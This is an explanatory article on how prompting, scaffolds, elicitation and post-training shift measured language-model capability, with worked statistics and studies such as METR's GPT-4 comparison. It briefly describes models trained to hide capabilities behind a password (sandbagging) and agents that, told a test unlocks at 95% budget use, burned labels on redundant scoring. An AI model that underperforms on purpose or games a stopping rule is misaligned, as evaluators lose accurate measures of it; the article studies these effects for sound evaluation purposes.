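# How prompting, coaching and post-training change measured AI ability, and what this means for forecasting the next models

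## What a capability score measures, and which ability a forecast is about

Developers, governments and independent testers measure what large language models can do by giving them sets of tasks, called benchmarks, and counting the successes. People use the scores to compare existing models and to estimate what the next ones will be able to do. Both uses are difficult because the same model can score very differently on the same benchmark, depending on how its developer trained it and how much help the tester gives it. The trend in past scores that a forecaster extrapolates therefore reflects training and help as well as ability.

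One possible remedy is to coach every model before the test, with examples, advice or extra training, and to forecast from the coached scores. These may be more stable from one model to the next than scores obtained without coaching. The strongest evidence for this comes from modest-sized open models on question-answering and mathematics tests, but most forecasts are about large agents.

### Training, prompts and scaffolds

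To make a language model, a developer first trains a network to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of documents. This stage is called pretraining, and it produces a base model, which continues text and has no particular tendency to answer questions. Given the line "What is the capital of France?", it may well produce "What is the capital of Germany?", because many web pages list one quiz question after another.

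Post-training is all the training that comes after pretraining. *Model Alignment, Prompting, and In-Context Learning*, a chapter of Dan Jurafsky and James Martin's textbook, divides it into instruction tuning, which trains the model to follow requests, and preference alignment, which uses a second model trained to rate how well a response fits human preferences. Nathan Lambert's textbook, *The RLHF Book*, describes the classic recipe. The developer first trains a language model to follow users' questions, then trains a reward model on data about human preferences. Finally, the language model generates answers, the reward model rates them, and the developer adjusts the language model towards the higher-rated ones. This last step is reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward. Developers now also use reinforcement learning on mathematics and programming tasks, where a program can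 check the answer.

The prompt is the text that the tester gives the model. A zero-shot prompt contains only the task, while a few-shot prompt puts some worked examples before it. Lambert reproduces a few-shot prompt in the style of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects. The prompt shows solved questions about the hypotenuse of a right triangle and the chemical symbol for sodium, then asks a new question about a theorem in calculus and ends with the words "Correct Answer:", a pattern that even a base model can continue.

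A scaffold is the software around a model that lets it act in steps, use tools and manage its memory. A coding scaffold, for example, runs the command that the model writes, returns any error message and prompts the model for the next command. Many testers call this a harness, which OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) defines to include prompts, tools, control logic, memory and retries. A harness can change a model's score greatly. In an extreme case that Nathan Lambert cites in his 2026 lecture *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation*, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 0% with no harness and 97.1% with a hand-crafted one in one environment of the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark.

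### Capability and propensity

Capability is what a model can do with a stated amount of help. Propensity is what it tends to do by default, including how much effort it spends before it stops. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) makes the same distinction.

The words "stated amount of help" matter because capability can be defined with or without reference to the test. *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs* (2026) ties capability to "a stated evaluation protocol", which makes it observable to a tester. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) summarises a philosophical account in which a system has a capability exactly when it would reliably succeed if it "tried". If a better prompt raises a score, the protocol definition implies that the tester has measured a capability under different help, while the philosophical one implies that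 the system already had the capability and the first prompt failed to bring it out. The protocol definition is more useful to a forecaster because nobody can observe trying directly, but the philosophical one explains why testers give help at all.

Propensities affect scores too, and in a different way from capabilities. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, give the case of a system that is good at assigning staff to tasks but has a bias about age or gender. It produces poor assignments although it could produce optimal ones where those factors are absent. Their mathematics starts from item response theory, the standard statistical model of human test results, which puts the chance of success at

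P = σ(a(θ − b)).

θ is the test taker's capability, b is the difficulty of the task, a sets how steeply the chance rises, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. More capability always helps. For a propensity they multiply two such curves,

P = A · σ(a(θ − l)) · σ(a(u − θ)),

where θ is now the strength of the tendency and A rescales the peak to 1. Success is likely only between a lower limit l and an upper limit u. Suppose a model must choose between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The expected values are $10, $15 and $5, so a model that is too cautious misses the best option, and so does one that is too reckless. Across six families of models, propensity and capability together predicted performance better than either did alone. The researchers had pushed the propensities up and down on purpose, and had written easy questions so that ability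 would not get in the way, so the result is less informative about hard tasks.

Agents also do best with a moderate amount of effort. METR (2024), an organisation that tests AI systems for autonomous abilities, lists typical agent failures in its testing guidelines. Some agents do part of a task and suggest that somebody else finish it, or give up with plenty of their token budget left (a token is a fragment of text, often a short word). Others check each step so carefully that they run out of budget before finishing. METR calls quitting early a "spurious" failure and would not let it lower a capability score, since a little training or a reminder about the remaining budget can fix it. It treats excessive checking as a trade-off, because a correction that helps on one kind of task may hurt on another. METR describes these categories as informed guesses that it had not confirmed by experiment.

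### How much help a tester can give

Elicitation is everything a tester does to get a model to show its ability. Official definitions differ on how far it should go. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, says it should aim for the full range of capabilities "that can likely be attained". NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from an international network of governments' AI testing bodies, says it need only reach the level relevant to what the tester wants to measure, not necessarily the upper bound.

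The kinds of help can be roughly ranked, with the bare task at the lowest level. Everything above that level can count as coached elicitation, a broad term for helping a model with how to do a task without giving it the answers.

| Help | What the tester does | Access it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Bare task | Poses the task and adds nothing | Any text interface, including the public product |
| Worked examples | Puts solved tasks of the same kind first | A text interface and a few solved tasks from outside the test |
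| Strategy advice | Suggests a method, such as reasoning step by step or checking the result | A text interface and some knowledge of the task |
| Tools and a scaffold | Lets the model run code, search or work in a loop | A programming interface, an isolated computer to work on, a larger token budget |
| Automatic prompt optimisation | Has software or another model rewrite the prompt and keeps the versions that score best | A programming interface, separate tasks with a scoring method, money for many runs |
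| Supervised fine-tuning | Trains the model further on correct solutions | The model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) or a fine-tuning service, and the solutions |
| Reinforcement learning | Lets the model attempt tasks and adjusts its weights to favour successes | The weights or a training service, a reliable grader, usually far more computation |

Fine-tuning requires much more access to a model than prompt optimisation does. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) separates methods that modify only the input, such as few-shot prompting, from fine-tuning, which changes the model itself. Anyone with an account can try changing the input, but to fine-tune a model an outsider needs published weights or the developer's cooperation. Developers that sign the EU code commit to giving evaluation teams adequate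 access, including, as appropriate, access to a model's internal activations and to the version with the fewest safety restrictions. Under the code, at least 20 business days is considered appropriate for most such evaluations.

More intervention usually draws out more of a model's ability. *The Elicitation Game* trained models to reveal certain capabilities only after a password, then tried to recover them without it. Fine-tuning worked best and few-shot prompting worked passably. But more intervention does not guarantee a higher score, and strategy advice in particular can lower it. *You Don't Need Prompt Engineering Anymore* (2025) compared a bare question, a simple request for step-by-step reasoning and an elaborate set of rules on a sample of 100 problems. OpenAI's gpt-4o scored 88%, 93% and 97% respectively. Its successor gpt-5 scored 97%, 99% and 97%. The drop from 99% to 97% is only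 two problems, but on the full benchmark gpt-5 again did worse with the rules than with the simple request, by 2.36 percentage points. A tester who kept using the best prompt for gpt-4o would have slightly underestimated gpt-5.

How much automatic optimisation raises a score depends on the helper model. In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), a stronger model, Opus 4.7, wrote scaffolds for a weaker one, GPT-5.4-mini. The same weaker model's average accuracy was 0.711 when Opus worked at low reasoning effort and 0.856 when it worked at the highest setting. A forecaster who uses this rung has to expect scores on it to rise as helper models improve. The tester also has to keep the tasks used for tuning separate from those used for the final score. NAAIMES calls mixing them one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. As a starting point, it suggests two to five items for exploration,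 70–80% of the items for tuning and 20–30% for the reported result.

A model's elicitation gap is the difference between its score under one level of help and its score under the best known help. The gap can widen without any change to the model if someone finds a better method.

### From few-shot to zero-shot testing

Few-shot prompts became standard because base models needed them. Testers usually included five examples for MMLU and eight for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They often compared the probabilities that the model assigned to each answer option instead of asking for a written answer, so they didn't have to read badly formatted replies. Then researchers found that examples with intermediate steps, known as chain of thought, raised mathematics scores sharply. They soon found that the instruction "Let's think step by step" had a similar effect.

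Instruction tuning removed the original need for few-shot prompts, because a post-trained model can answer a question without examples, but testing habits changed more slowly. Lambert, who worked on the open post-training project Tülu 3, recalls that many of its evaluations still mixed zero-shot and few-shot prompts in the summer of 2024. Lambert says that everyone was using zero-shot prompts by early 2025, and that few-shot prompting of a post-trained model is now very rare unless the model was not trained for the task.

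OpenAI favors simple instructions in *simple-evals*, its public library of test code, because it thinks they better reflect performance in realistic use. It describes few-shot and role-playing prompts as carryovers from testing base models and models that were worse at following instructions. The library departs slightly from this approach. Its preferred setting lets the model reason before it answers, and its results table still lists a three-example version of DROP, a reading-comprehension test.

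A good argument for zero-shot tests, which supply no solved examples, is that they resemble realistic use. Most people type a request and take what comes back. If a model needs five solved examples to do a task, it will fail for the typical user, and a test that supplies the examples will mislead that user. Zero-shot tests are also cheap and easy to repeat, and their results depend less on the tester's skill. In effect, post-training has already built much of the coaching into the model before it is tested.

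Two models can answer the same bare question after very different amounts of coaching. Some benchmarks come with practice problems that make useful training data, and developers do not disclose which public benchmarks they tuned for, as Lambert notes.

At least for agents, users now get more than the bare model. Programmers tend to use a model inside a coding product, with tools and memory attached. OpenAI asks outside evaluators of its models' capabilities to run at least a baseline through Codex, its coding agent, because a test through a stripped-down interface would leave out what users rely on. A realistic test of this kind of work therefore includes a scaffold, even if the user adds no advice.

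### Four abilities a forecast may be about

Forecasters need to specify whose success they are predicting. The forecast "the next model will solve half of these tasks" can be false for an ordinary user on release day but true for a company that fine-tunes the model a month later.

A forecast may concern what the next model does by default at release. The bare task is a suitable test for this, run through the product's own scaffold if people will use the model as an agent. Such a forecast covers what the model tends to do as well as what it can do, so it depends on decisions the developer may not have made yet, such as how long the model should keep working before it stops. Someone estimating how many customer queries a chatbot will resolve without special preparation needs this kind of forecast, and coached scores would mislead them.

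A forecast about what a skilled user gets from the model calls for elicitation methods ranging from worked examples to automatic prompt optimisation. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, observes that malicious actors differ in their ability to apply elicitation techniques, their knowledge of the subject and their computing resources. The European Commission's code accordingly requires testers at least to match the elicitation abilities of the relevant misusers and to reproduce the scaffolds and tools of expected use. An evaluation that uses weaker prompts than a competent criminal would write underestimates the risk from that criminal, even if it accurately reflects ordinary use.

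Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning can be used to test what a model can do after adaptation. This ability matters whenever someone other than the original developer could change the weights. METR mentions models that are openly released, stolen or modified by a laboratory's own employees. A more everyday case is a firm that trains a model on its own records. METR says it aims to measure what is "likely to be accessible with plausible amounts of post-training enhancement", without requiring the evaluator to carry out all of the enhancement first. What counts as plausible is a judgement that depends on who holds the weights and how much time and money they have.

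The most that anyone could ever get from the model is the hardest target, and no rung reaches it. Every score is a lower bound on it, provided the success doesn't come from cheating or from answers in the training data. In a cyber evaluation by UK AISI that OpenAI describes, raising the token budget from 10 million to 100 million improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at the highest budget tested. OpenAI recommends describing such a result as performance under a given harness and budget, not as a ceiling. A forecaster interested in the ceiling should start from the strongest elicitation available and add an allowance for methods nobody has tried yet. The size of that allowance is a guess, though past improvements can inform it.

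### Preparation and ability

Preparation is how familiar a model already is with a kind of task and its format, apart from its underlying ability. An invented example shows how it can upset a comparison. Suppose that

success = preparation × ability,

with both quantities between 0 and 1. Model X is the abler of two models, but its developer never trained it on anything like the test. Model Y has had plenty of practice. The tester then coaches both until their preparation reaches 0.95.

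| Model | Ability | Preparation at first | Zero-shot score | Preparation after coaching | Coached score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.8 | 0.25 | 20% | 0.95 | 76% |
| Y | 0.6 | 0.90 | 54% | 0.95 | 57% |

The order reverses. Dividing one score by the other shows why:

score of X / score of Y = (preparation of X / preparation of Y) × (ability of X / ability of Y).

At first, the ratio of X's preparation to the other model's is 0.28 and the ratio of their abilities is 1.33. These multiply to a score ratio of 0.37, so X looks much weaker. When both models are equally prepared, preparation cancels and only the ratio of abilities remains, even if preparation is low. With both at 0.5, the scores would be 40% and 30%, and X would still lead by a ratio of 1.33.

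Y's zero-shot lead is real for anyone who wants an answer today and won't coach the model, but zero-shot scores can mislead forecasts. Suppose X's successor has the same ability, 0.8, but its developer has added practice material that raises preparation from 0.25 to 0.9. Its zero-shot score rises from 20% to 72%. A trend line through those two points would project more large gains, but preparation can't supply them because it is already close to its maximum. Suppose instead that the developer raises ability to 0.9 and leaves preparation at 0.25. The zero-shot score rises only to 22.5%, while a coached score would rise from 76% to 85.5%.

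Real testers give uneven help too, sometimes for lack of time. METR estimates an AI agent's time horizon, which is the length of task the agent can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long the task takes a human. According to *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026), METR spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning scaffolds for two of the models in its original time-horizon study and gave the rest lighter elicitation. METR's study treats the horizons as lower bounds, but they can still distort a trend if some are further below the true value than others.

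The formula is a fairly crude simplification. A model that guesses at random on a four-option test still scores about 25%, so its score does not fall towards zero as the formula implies. Preparation also has several parts, and a model may give every answer in the right format without being able to choose the right method. Long training can teach the task itself, which raises ability as well as preparation, so the coached score no longer describes the original model. The same training may also fail to bring two models to the same 0.95, because one that learns slowly may stop well short of it. Experiments with train-before-test, the practice of giving every model the same task-specific training before comparing scores, could check this.

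## Measuring how much the prompt and the agent software change a score

A tester can measure how much the prompt matters by changing only the prompt. This takes several prompts that ask for the same thing, and several runs of each, because a model usually picks its words partly at random and can answer the same prompt differently each time. Setting the randomness (the "temperature") to zero doesn't fully remove this variation. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) cites a study in which differences in computing infrastructure alone produced a standard deviation in accuracy of up to nine percentage points at temperature zero.

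Messing requires the prompts to differ only in wording, with the same task, content, answer format, amount of reasoning and scoring method. One prompt written for MMLU failed this requirement because it left out the instruction to answer with a letter, and many responses broke off before giving one. Without that prompt, wording accounted for only 2.7% of the variance in the estimated score. Including it and counting the broken-off responses as wrong would have raised the share to 70%, so one bad prompt can make models that are fairly robust to wording look very sensitive to it.

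### Separating prompt effects from sampling noise

Suppose a tester writes four equivalent prompts for a test of 256 questions and runs each prompt four times. The scores below are invented.

| Prompt | Scores in four runs (%) | Average (%) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 61, 58, 62, 59 | 60 |
| B | 63, 65, 60, 64 | 63 |
| C | 67, 64, 65, 68 | 66 |
| D | 69, 67, 68, 64 | 67 |

The four prompts' average scores range from 60% to 67%, but some of that spread is due to chance. Runs of the same prompt have a variance of 4, or a standard deviation of 2 points, so chance gives an average of four runs a variance of 4/4 = 1. The variance of the four averages is 10, so the prompts account for 10 − 1 = 9, a standard deviation of 3 points.

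*p1* (2026) uses the same kind of subtraction on real tests. On AIME, a mathematics competition, randomness in the model's outputs caused most of the variation, while on IFBench, a test of following instructions, some prompts really did score better than others. Without repeat runs, a tester could mistake random variation like that on AIME for a real difference between prompts.

A fair report of the invented test would give the mean of 64%, the range of 60–67%, the number of prompts and both standard deviations. The range alone is hard to interpret because it tends to grow as the tester tries more prompts.

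An ordinary confidence interval leaves prompt variation out. For a single run of a single prompt, testers usually calculate the standard error as

√(p(1 − p)/N) = √(0.64 × 0.36/256) = 0.03,

or 3 points, where p is the share of correct answers and N the number of questions. This covers luck in which questions are on the test and luck in how the model answers them. It can't cover the prompt, since a single prompt gives no information about how others would have done. A simplified version of Messing's formula adds the missing term:

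variance of the mean score = Q/N + P/V + R/(N × V × K).

Q is the variance between questions, P the variance between prompts and R the variance between runs on the same question. V is the number of prompts and K the number of runs per prompt. The full formula also allows for a rewording that helps on some questions and hurts on others. In the example, Q/N is 5, P is 9 and R/N is 4. Extra questions shrink the first and last terms but do not change P/V.

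| Test | Standard error without prompt variation (points) | With prompt variation (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 256 questions, one prompt, one run | 3.0 | 4.2 |
| 2,304 questions, one prompt, one run | 1.0 | 3.2 |
| 256 questions, four prompts, four runs each | 2.3 | 2.7 |

With 2,304 questions, the ordinary 95% interval is only about 2 points either side of the score. A tester who happened to choose prompt A would get an interval of roughly 58–62%, which excludes the average across prompts. More questions make the tester more confident in a score that depends on an arbitrary choice of prompt. Messing found this pattern on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two models' answers. Intervals calculated from one prompt and one AI judge should have contained the average across all prompts and judges 95% of the time. They contained it only 78% of the time with 2,000 matches,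 and more often with 100.

How much the prompt changes a score depends on the test. On MMLU, the questions accounted for about 80% of the variance and scores with the four valid prompts ranged from 83.9% to 85.3%, so a tester with a small budget should add questions first. In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026), prompts explained 36% of the variance in how original the models' ideas were but only 4% of the variance in how many they produced. A small pilot with a few prompts and repeat runs is probably the only way to know how much the prompt matters on a given test.

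### A single character between examples

Few-shot prompts need a separator between examples, such as a new line or a comma. In *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025) varied only this separator, trying 30 punctuation marks and other symbols. They tested open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families on MMLU, ARC-Challenge (school science questions) and CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge), and also tested GPT-4o on MMLU.

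| Model | Worst MMLU score (%) | Best MMLU score (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33.7 | 52.0 | 18.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 41.5 | 65.0 | 23.5 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 30.8 | 60.2 | 29.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 64.2 | 80.2 | 16.1 |
| GPT-4o | 33.0 | 78.6 | 45.6 |

The researchers could put any of the three small models in the lead by choosing the right separator character. Larger models weren't reliably less sensitive to the choice. On CommonsenseQA, the 70-billion-parameter Llama's score varied by 40 points and the 8-billion-parameter one's by 29. GPT-4o averaged 69.3% with a standard deviation of 8.8 points, but this result is less dramatic than it looks because the question mark, the separator with its lowest score, accounts for more than half of the variance.

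Fine-tuning a small Llama model on data with varied separators did not make it more robust, perhaps because the training data contained no prompts with lists of examples. Adding a line to the prompt that named the separator worked better, raising the average scores of all three models tested by 1.5 to 27.9 points, depending on the model and test. Qwen, for example, gained 14.2 points on MMLU. New lines and exclamation marks worked well as separators even when the prompt didn't name them. In a simple lookup task, using a new line instead of a space increased the model's attention to the relevant entry by 25%, which suggests that a bad separator makes the examples harder to tell apart.

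This complicates the idea that coaching stabilises scores. Worked examples are a form of coaching, and here they introduced a formatting choice that a zero-shot prompt doesn't have. But the remedy, telling the model how to read the examples, is also coaching.

### Whether newer models are less sensitive

Some apparent prompt sensitivity comes from the scoring. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, tested seven models with 12 prompt templates each and scored the answers in two ways. Traditional scoring compared the probabilities of the answer options or matched the text against a fixed pattern. The alternative used a second model, an AI judge, to decide whether the response meant the same as the correct answer. Under traditional scoring, Gemma 2's accuracy on ARC-Challenge ranged from 25% to 90% across templates, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the AI judge,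 the standard deviation was half a point. The rank order of the four open models also became much more consistent across templates, with the average correlation rising from 0.30 to 0.92. On a mathematics test whose traditional scorer already recognised equivalent expressions, scores were about equally stable under both methods.

A model's total score can stay nearly the same across prompts while many of its individual answers change between right and wrong. Human annotators who checked a sample of the responses found that 27% of questions changed in this way depending on the template, and 48% did so on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (2026) reports a legal test on which rewriting the prompt changed the total by one correct answer, although 13–17 individual outcomes changed. Some of those outcomes might also have changed if the same prompt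 had been rerun.

*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) gives evidence that small changes to a prompt still lower newer models' scores. It added typos, stray spaces, quotation marks, irrelevant personas and paraphrases to standard benchmarks. When the most harmful version of each kind of change was used, Claude Opus 4.5 lost an average of 2.6 points across the kinds, GPT-5 lost 5.1, and the open models lost between 3.6 and 11.5. A single change altered the ranking of the six open models in 63% of cases. Step-by-step reasoning reduced Claude's loss under the most harmful word-level changes only from 2.8 to 2.4 points.

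These two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Typos and stray characters caused most of the score losses in *Brittlebench*, and a careful tester would not write a prompt full of typos. With paraphrases alone, every model except GPT-5 lost 1.2 points or less. GPT-5 lost 5.7, but the researchers ran it with minimal reasoning. They also ran each condition only once, so their estimate that prompt changes cause up to half of the variance in a model's scores includes sampling noise, as they acknowledge.

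The evidence on what reduces sensitivity is also mixed. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (Qin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared 50 open models and found that larger size, fine-tuning and few-shot examples were all associated with lower sensitivity. It measured how combinations of words in the prompt affect the model's output, so its findings may not hold for accuracy. A review in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) concludes that instruction tuning raises average performance but leaves most of the sensitivity. In *Brittlebench*, rankings were generally more stable with few-shot prompts than with zero-shot ones, which modestly favours coached testing, but even the mildest changes reordered the models on about half of the tasks.

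*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models as agents. The models were released between early 2024 and mid-2026, up to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The tasks came from GAIA, a set of research tasks for a general assistant, and τ-bench, which simulates customer service. The agents attempted five paraphrases of each task and also ran the original version five times. Sensitivity to paraphrasing varied widely between models, and the latest ones were only modestly better. Oddly, most agents coped well when the researchers made their tools fail at random.

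So newer models are probably less sensitive to clean rewording of the prompt than the most alarming results imply, at least when the scoring is sound. But their scores still vary by a few points, which is as large as many of the gaps forecasters want to extrapolate.

### Finding the best prompt for each model

Averaging a model's scores over prompts estimates its score with a typical prompt, while optimising the prompt separately for each model is closer to what a skilled user would do.

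*Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models* (Aali, Mohsin and colleagues, 2025) tested five prompting methods on six models and seven benchmarks. Each model's best method beat the standard prompt by 6 points on average, and rankings changed on five of the seven benchmarks. On the mathematics test GSM8K, GPT-4o trailed Gemini 2.0 Flash by 81.1% to 84.0% with the standard prompt but led by 90.7% to 84.2% with each model's best method. Other reversals are less convincing. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, o3 Mini went from leading Claude 3.7 Sonnet by 0.8 points to trailing it by 2.2, but each score was uncertain by about 3 points.

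Most of the gain came from asking for step-by-step reasoning, which raised the average score from 61.4% to 66.2%. The two optimisers that also searched for good examples reached 66.3%. The smallest model, Qwen3 4B, gained 12.6 points. The only reasoning model, o3 Mini, gained 2.3 points, presumably because its post-training had already trained it to reason before answering. Its lead over the second-best model shrank from 6 points to 3.

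After optimisation, five of the six models varied more in rank from benchmark to benchmark. If coaching mainly removed differences in preparation and left one underlying ability, one might expect ranks to vary less, though seven benchmarks and six models are too few to settle this.

Rankings changed even more for a different set of models. In *Optimization before Evaluation*, Sadjoli, Siefken and colleagues (2026) optimised the instructions for five models from 2024 on three public benchmarks and five of the software company SAP's own datasets. They compared the rankings before and after with Kendall's tau, which is 1 if every pair of models keeps its order and −1 if every pair reverses. Tau averaged 0.23, which means that, ignoring ties, about six of the ten pairs kept their order and four reversed. It ranged from −0.40 on a consultancy task to 0.95 on sorting requests to a digital assistant.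 The researchers did not repeat the optimisation, so some of the reversals could be luck, and they withheld the models' names, which makes the work hard to reproduce.

The effect persists in more recent models. *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026) ran 141 prompt optimisations on eight models solving chess puzzles. Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite scored below two other models before optimisation and above both afterwards. The weakest models stayed far behind even when their scores improved.

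A tester who reports only the best prompt needs to state how many they tried. Messing calculates the expected inflation by multiplying the standard deviation of the scores by the expected maximum of K random draws from a standard normal distribution, where K is now the number of prompts tried. In the invented example, with a standard deviation of 3 points between prompts, the best of four would score about 3 points above average and the best of 27 about 6. Anyone who uses the best prompt may get a real advantage, but if the advantage came from noise, it will disappear on new questions.

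### Treating the scaffold as part of the prompt

Messing treats different scaffolds, the software that runs an agent, as different prompts because a scaffold includes the agent's standing instructions. He used data from Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 tasks that agents carry out by typing commands, with 17 models running under six scaffolds. The effect of a scaffold varied between models, with a standard deviation of 3.5 points. The benchmark's published intervals, which count only variation between reruns of the same tasks, don't overlap for four of the 16 pairs of models ranked next to each other. Once Messing allowed for the choice of tasks and scaffold, the intervals overlapped for all 16. METR's earlier comparison of scaffolds for GPT-4 also found that the choice of scaffold matters.

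A scaffold affects both how long an agent works and how well. Fulcrum Research, a group that studies long-running agents, designed a task that can measure both, *Inverse Rubric Optimization*. An agent has to discover what kind of poetry a hidden judge scores highly. The agent writes a prompt, a second model writes poems from it, and the judge, a third model, scores them against a rubric that the agent never sees. Each scored poem uses one "label" from a fixed budget. The agent can revise its prompt until the budget runs out, then submits a final version for a test on new topics. Scores are normalised so that 0 is the score of a poem-writing model with no guidance and 1 is the score of one that can see the rubric, although a good prompt could in principle exceed 1.

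In a second study, from June 2026, Fulcrum Research used Anthropic's Opus 4.6 as the agent and split its performance into efficiency, which is how much the score improves per label, and propensity, which is how many labels the agent uses before it stops. Left alone, agents given larger label budgets used more labels in total but a much smaller share of their budget.

The group first changed the prompt by adding two notes. One said that the task was learnable, that a near-perfect prompt existed and that an average score of around 4 was far from the best possible. The other gave general advice, such as testing very different hypotheses and running controlled comparisons. The learnability note alone raised GPT-5.5's score from 0.133 to 0.412 with a budget of 1,000 labels. With both notes and a budget of 10,000 labels, agents scored higher than before while using slightly fewer labels and about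 1.3 times as many tokens. They were thinking more about each result, so they used labels more efficiently.

Changes to the scaffold were better at making agents continue, but only if they also cleared the agent's working memory. In the "handoff" method, the software shut down any agent that tried to submit and started a new one in the same workspace, giving it the saved prompt, a summary by the previous agent and all the earlier results. A related method condensed the agent's history every 40,000 tokens. These two methods scored highest.

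Forcing the same agent to continue worked badly. One scaffold responded to each submission by telling the agent to work harder. In 13 of 15 runs at the largest budget, the agent eventually said it had exhausted its options or reached a plateau, with more than half of its labels left on average. Another scaffold told the agent that the final test would unlock once it had spent 95% of its budget. Agents responded by scoring very large batches of prompts they already had, which used up the labels and taught them little. METR's suggestion that reminding agents of their remaining budget can stop them from quitting early may therefore be too optimistic for some tasks.

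Starting new agents partway through also raised scores when agents were already using nearly all their labels. Fulcrum Research divided a budget of 1,000 labels into five stages of 200 and started a new agent for each stage. Like the agents with condensed histories, these agents scored higher and used about 2.4 times as many tokens for the same number of labels. With a budget of 100 labels, stages of ten labels did better than stages of 20. Neither a manager agent that divided the budget among assistants nor a long instruction to try really hard improved the scores.

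Together, the notes and the handoff roughly doubled the score at every budget tested, and they helped with each of the five judges. That is a large elicitation gap for help that contains nothing about any judge's tastes. But the evidence comes from one family of tasks, since all five judges graded poetry, and most of the experiments used a single model as the agent. The learnability note is also less general than it sounds, because it gives the agent a score known to be attainable. Fulcrum Research knew what was attainable because it had written the rubrics, but someone setting an agent to work on an open research problem usually wouldn't know whether a much better answer exists.

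### What to record with each score

Testers should record the prompt, scaffold, token budget and stopping rule for every score. The prompt record should include the exact text with its separators, the scoring method and the number of alternatives the tester tried. The scaffold record should include the software version, the tools and how the software handles memory. The budget record should include both what the agent could use and what it did use, because an agent that stopped with half its budget left needs different help from one that ran out. Budgets also tend to grow between generations of tests. The stopping record should show whether the agent decided when to finish, the software cut it off, or the software restarted it.

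Unless the budget is reported, even the ranking of two models can be ambiguous. In Fulcrum Research's first study, Fable 5 beat every other model when labels were scarce, but at the largest budget it levelled off at around the score of Opus 4.6. Differences in stopping rules can also distort a trend. If an older model could end its own run but a scaffold kept restarting its successor, the restarts would account for part of the rise in score.

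## Measuring how much post-training changes a score

The cleanest way to measure the effect of post-training is to take one base model, post-train it in several ways and give every version the same tests under the same conditions. The versions share their pretraining, so any difference in score that exceeds the noise comes from post-training.

Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) made many such comparisons with open models in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*. The table shows five versions of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small mathematics model from Alibaba. MATH-500 has 500 competition-style problems, and each year's AIME has 30.

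| Version | Post-training | MATH-500 (%) | AIME 2024 (%) | AIME 2025 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | None | 51.7 | 11.3 | 5.7 |
| Oat-Zero | Reinforcement learning | 73.5 | 16.0 | 6.7 |
| Instruct | Alibaba's own post-training | 74.7 | 12.0 | 11.7 |
| R1-Distill | Fine-tuning on solutions by a much larger model, DeepSeek-R1 | 84.9 | 28.7 | 22.3 |
| DeepScaleR | Reinforcement learning on top of R1-Distill | 87.8 | 37.0 | 30.3 |

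On AIME 2025, the best version scores more than five times as high as the base model. But the first three versions could write at most 4,096 tokens per answer, while the last two could write up to 32,768. Long reasoning is part of what R1-Distill learned, so equalising the limits would remove some of the effect the comparison is meant to measure.

Identical prompts can be unfair too. Hochlehnert and colleagues found that instruction-tuned models lose accuracy without their chat template, the markers that separate the user's turn from the model's. Base models such as Qwen2.5-Math may do better without one. For a forecast about ability, it is probably better to give each version the prompt that suits it, because a poor prompt for the base model makes post-training look more powerful than it was.

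### METR's test of GPT-4 before and after post-training

METR made this kind of comparison with a frontier model, GPT-4, in March 2024 to learn how much safety margin evaluators should leave for later improvements by the developer or by someone who steals the weights. It tested the base model, the first public release and the June 2023 update. It left out GPT-4 Turbo, which probably had a different base model.

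The test had 195 tasks in 12 families, such as repairing a server, copying a simple web game and estimating quantities without internet access. Question answering and reasoning made up about 61% of the total weight. Each agent could use up to 500,000 tokens per task, which METR intended to be at least ten times what an efficient solution needed.

With a simple scaffold that let the model run commands and Python code, the base model succeeded on 5% of tasks (95% interval ±2 points) and the June 2023 release on 30% (±6 points). Post-training raised the score about as much as switching METR's best agent from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4 did.

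METR then tried to improve on the 30% score without changing the main model. It adopted OpenAI's chat format and added tools for browsing, editing files and structured reasoning. Finally, it had the model propose eight actions at every step and used a reward model, trained on 8,947 human ratings, to pick one. The score rose to 38%, again with an interval of 6 points either side, but the gain was not statistically significant. As a rough check, treating the two scores as independent gives the 8-point gain a 95% interval of √(6² + 6²) = 8.5 points either side, which just includes zero. Two public scaffolds, AutoGPT and a version of ReAct, scored noticeably lower than METR's simplest scaffold with the same model.

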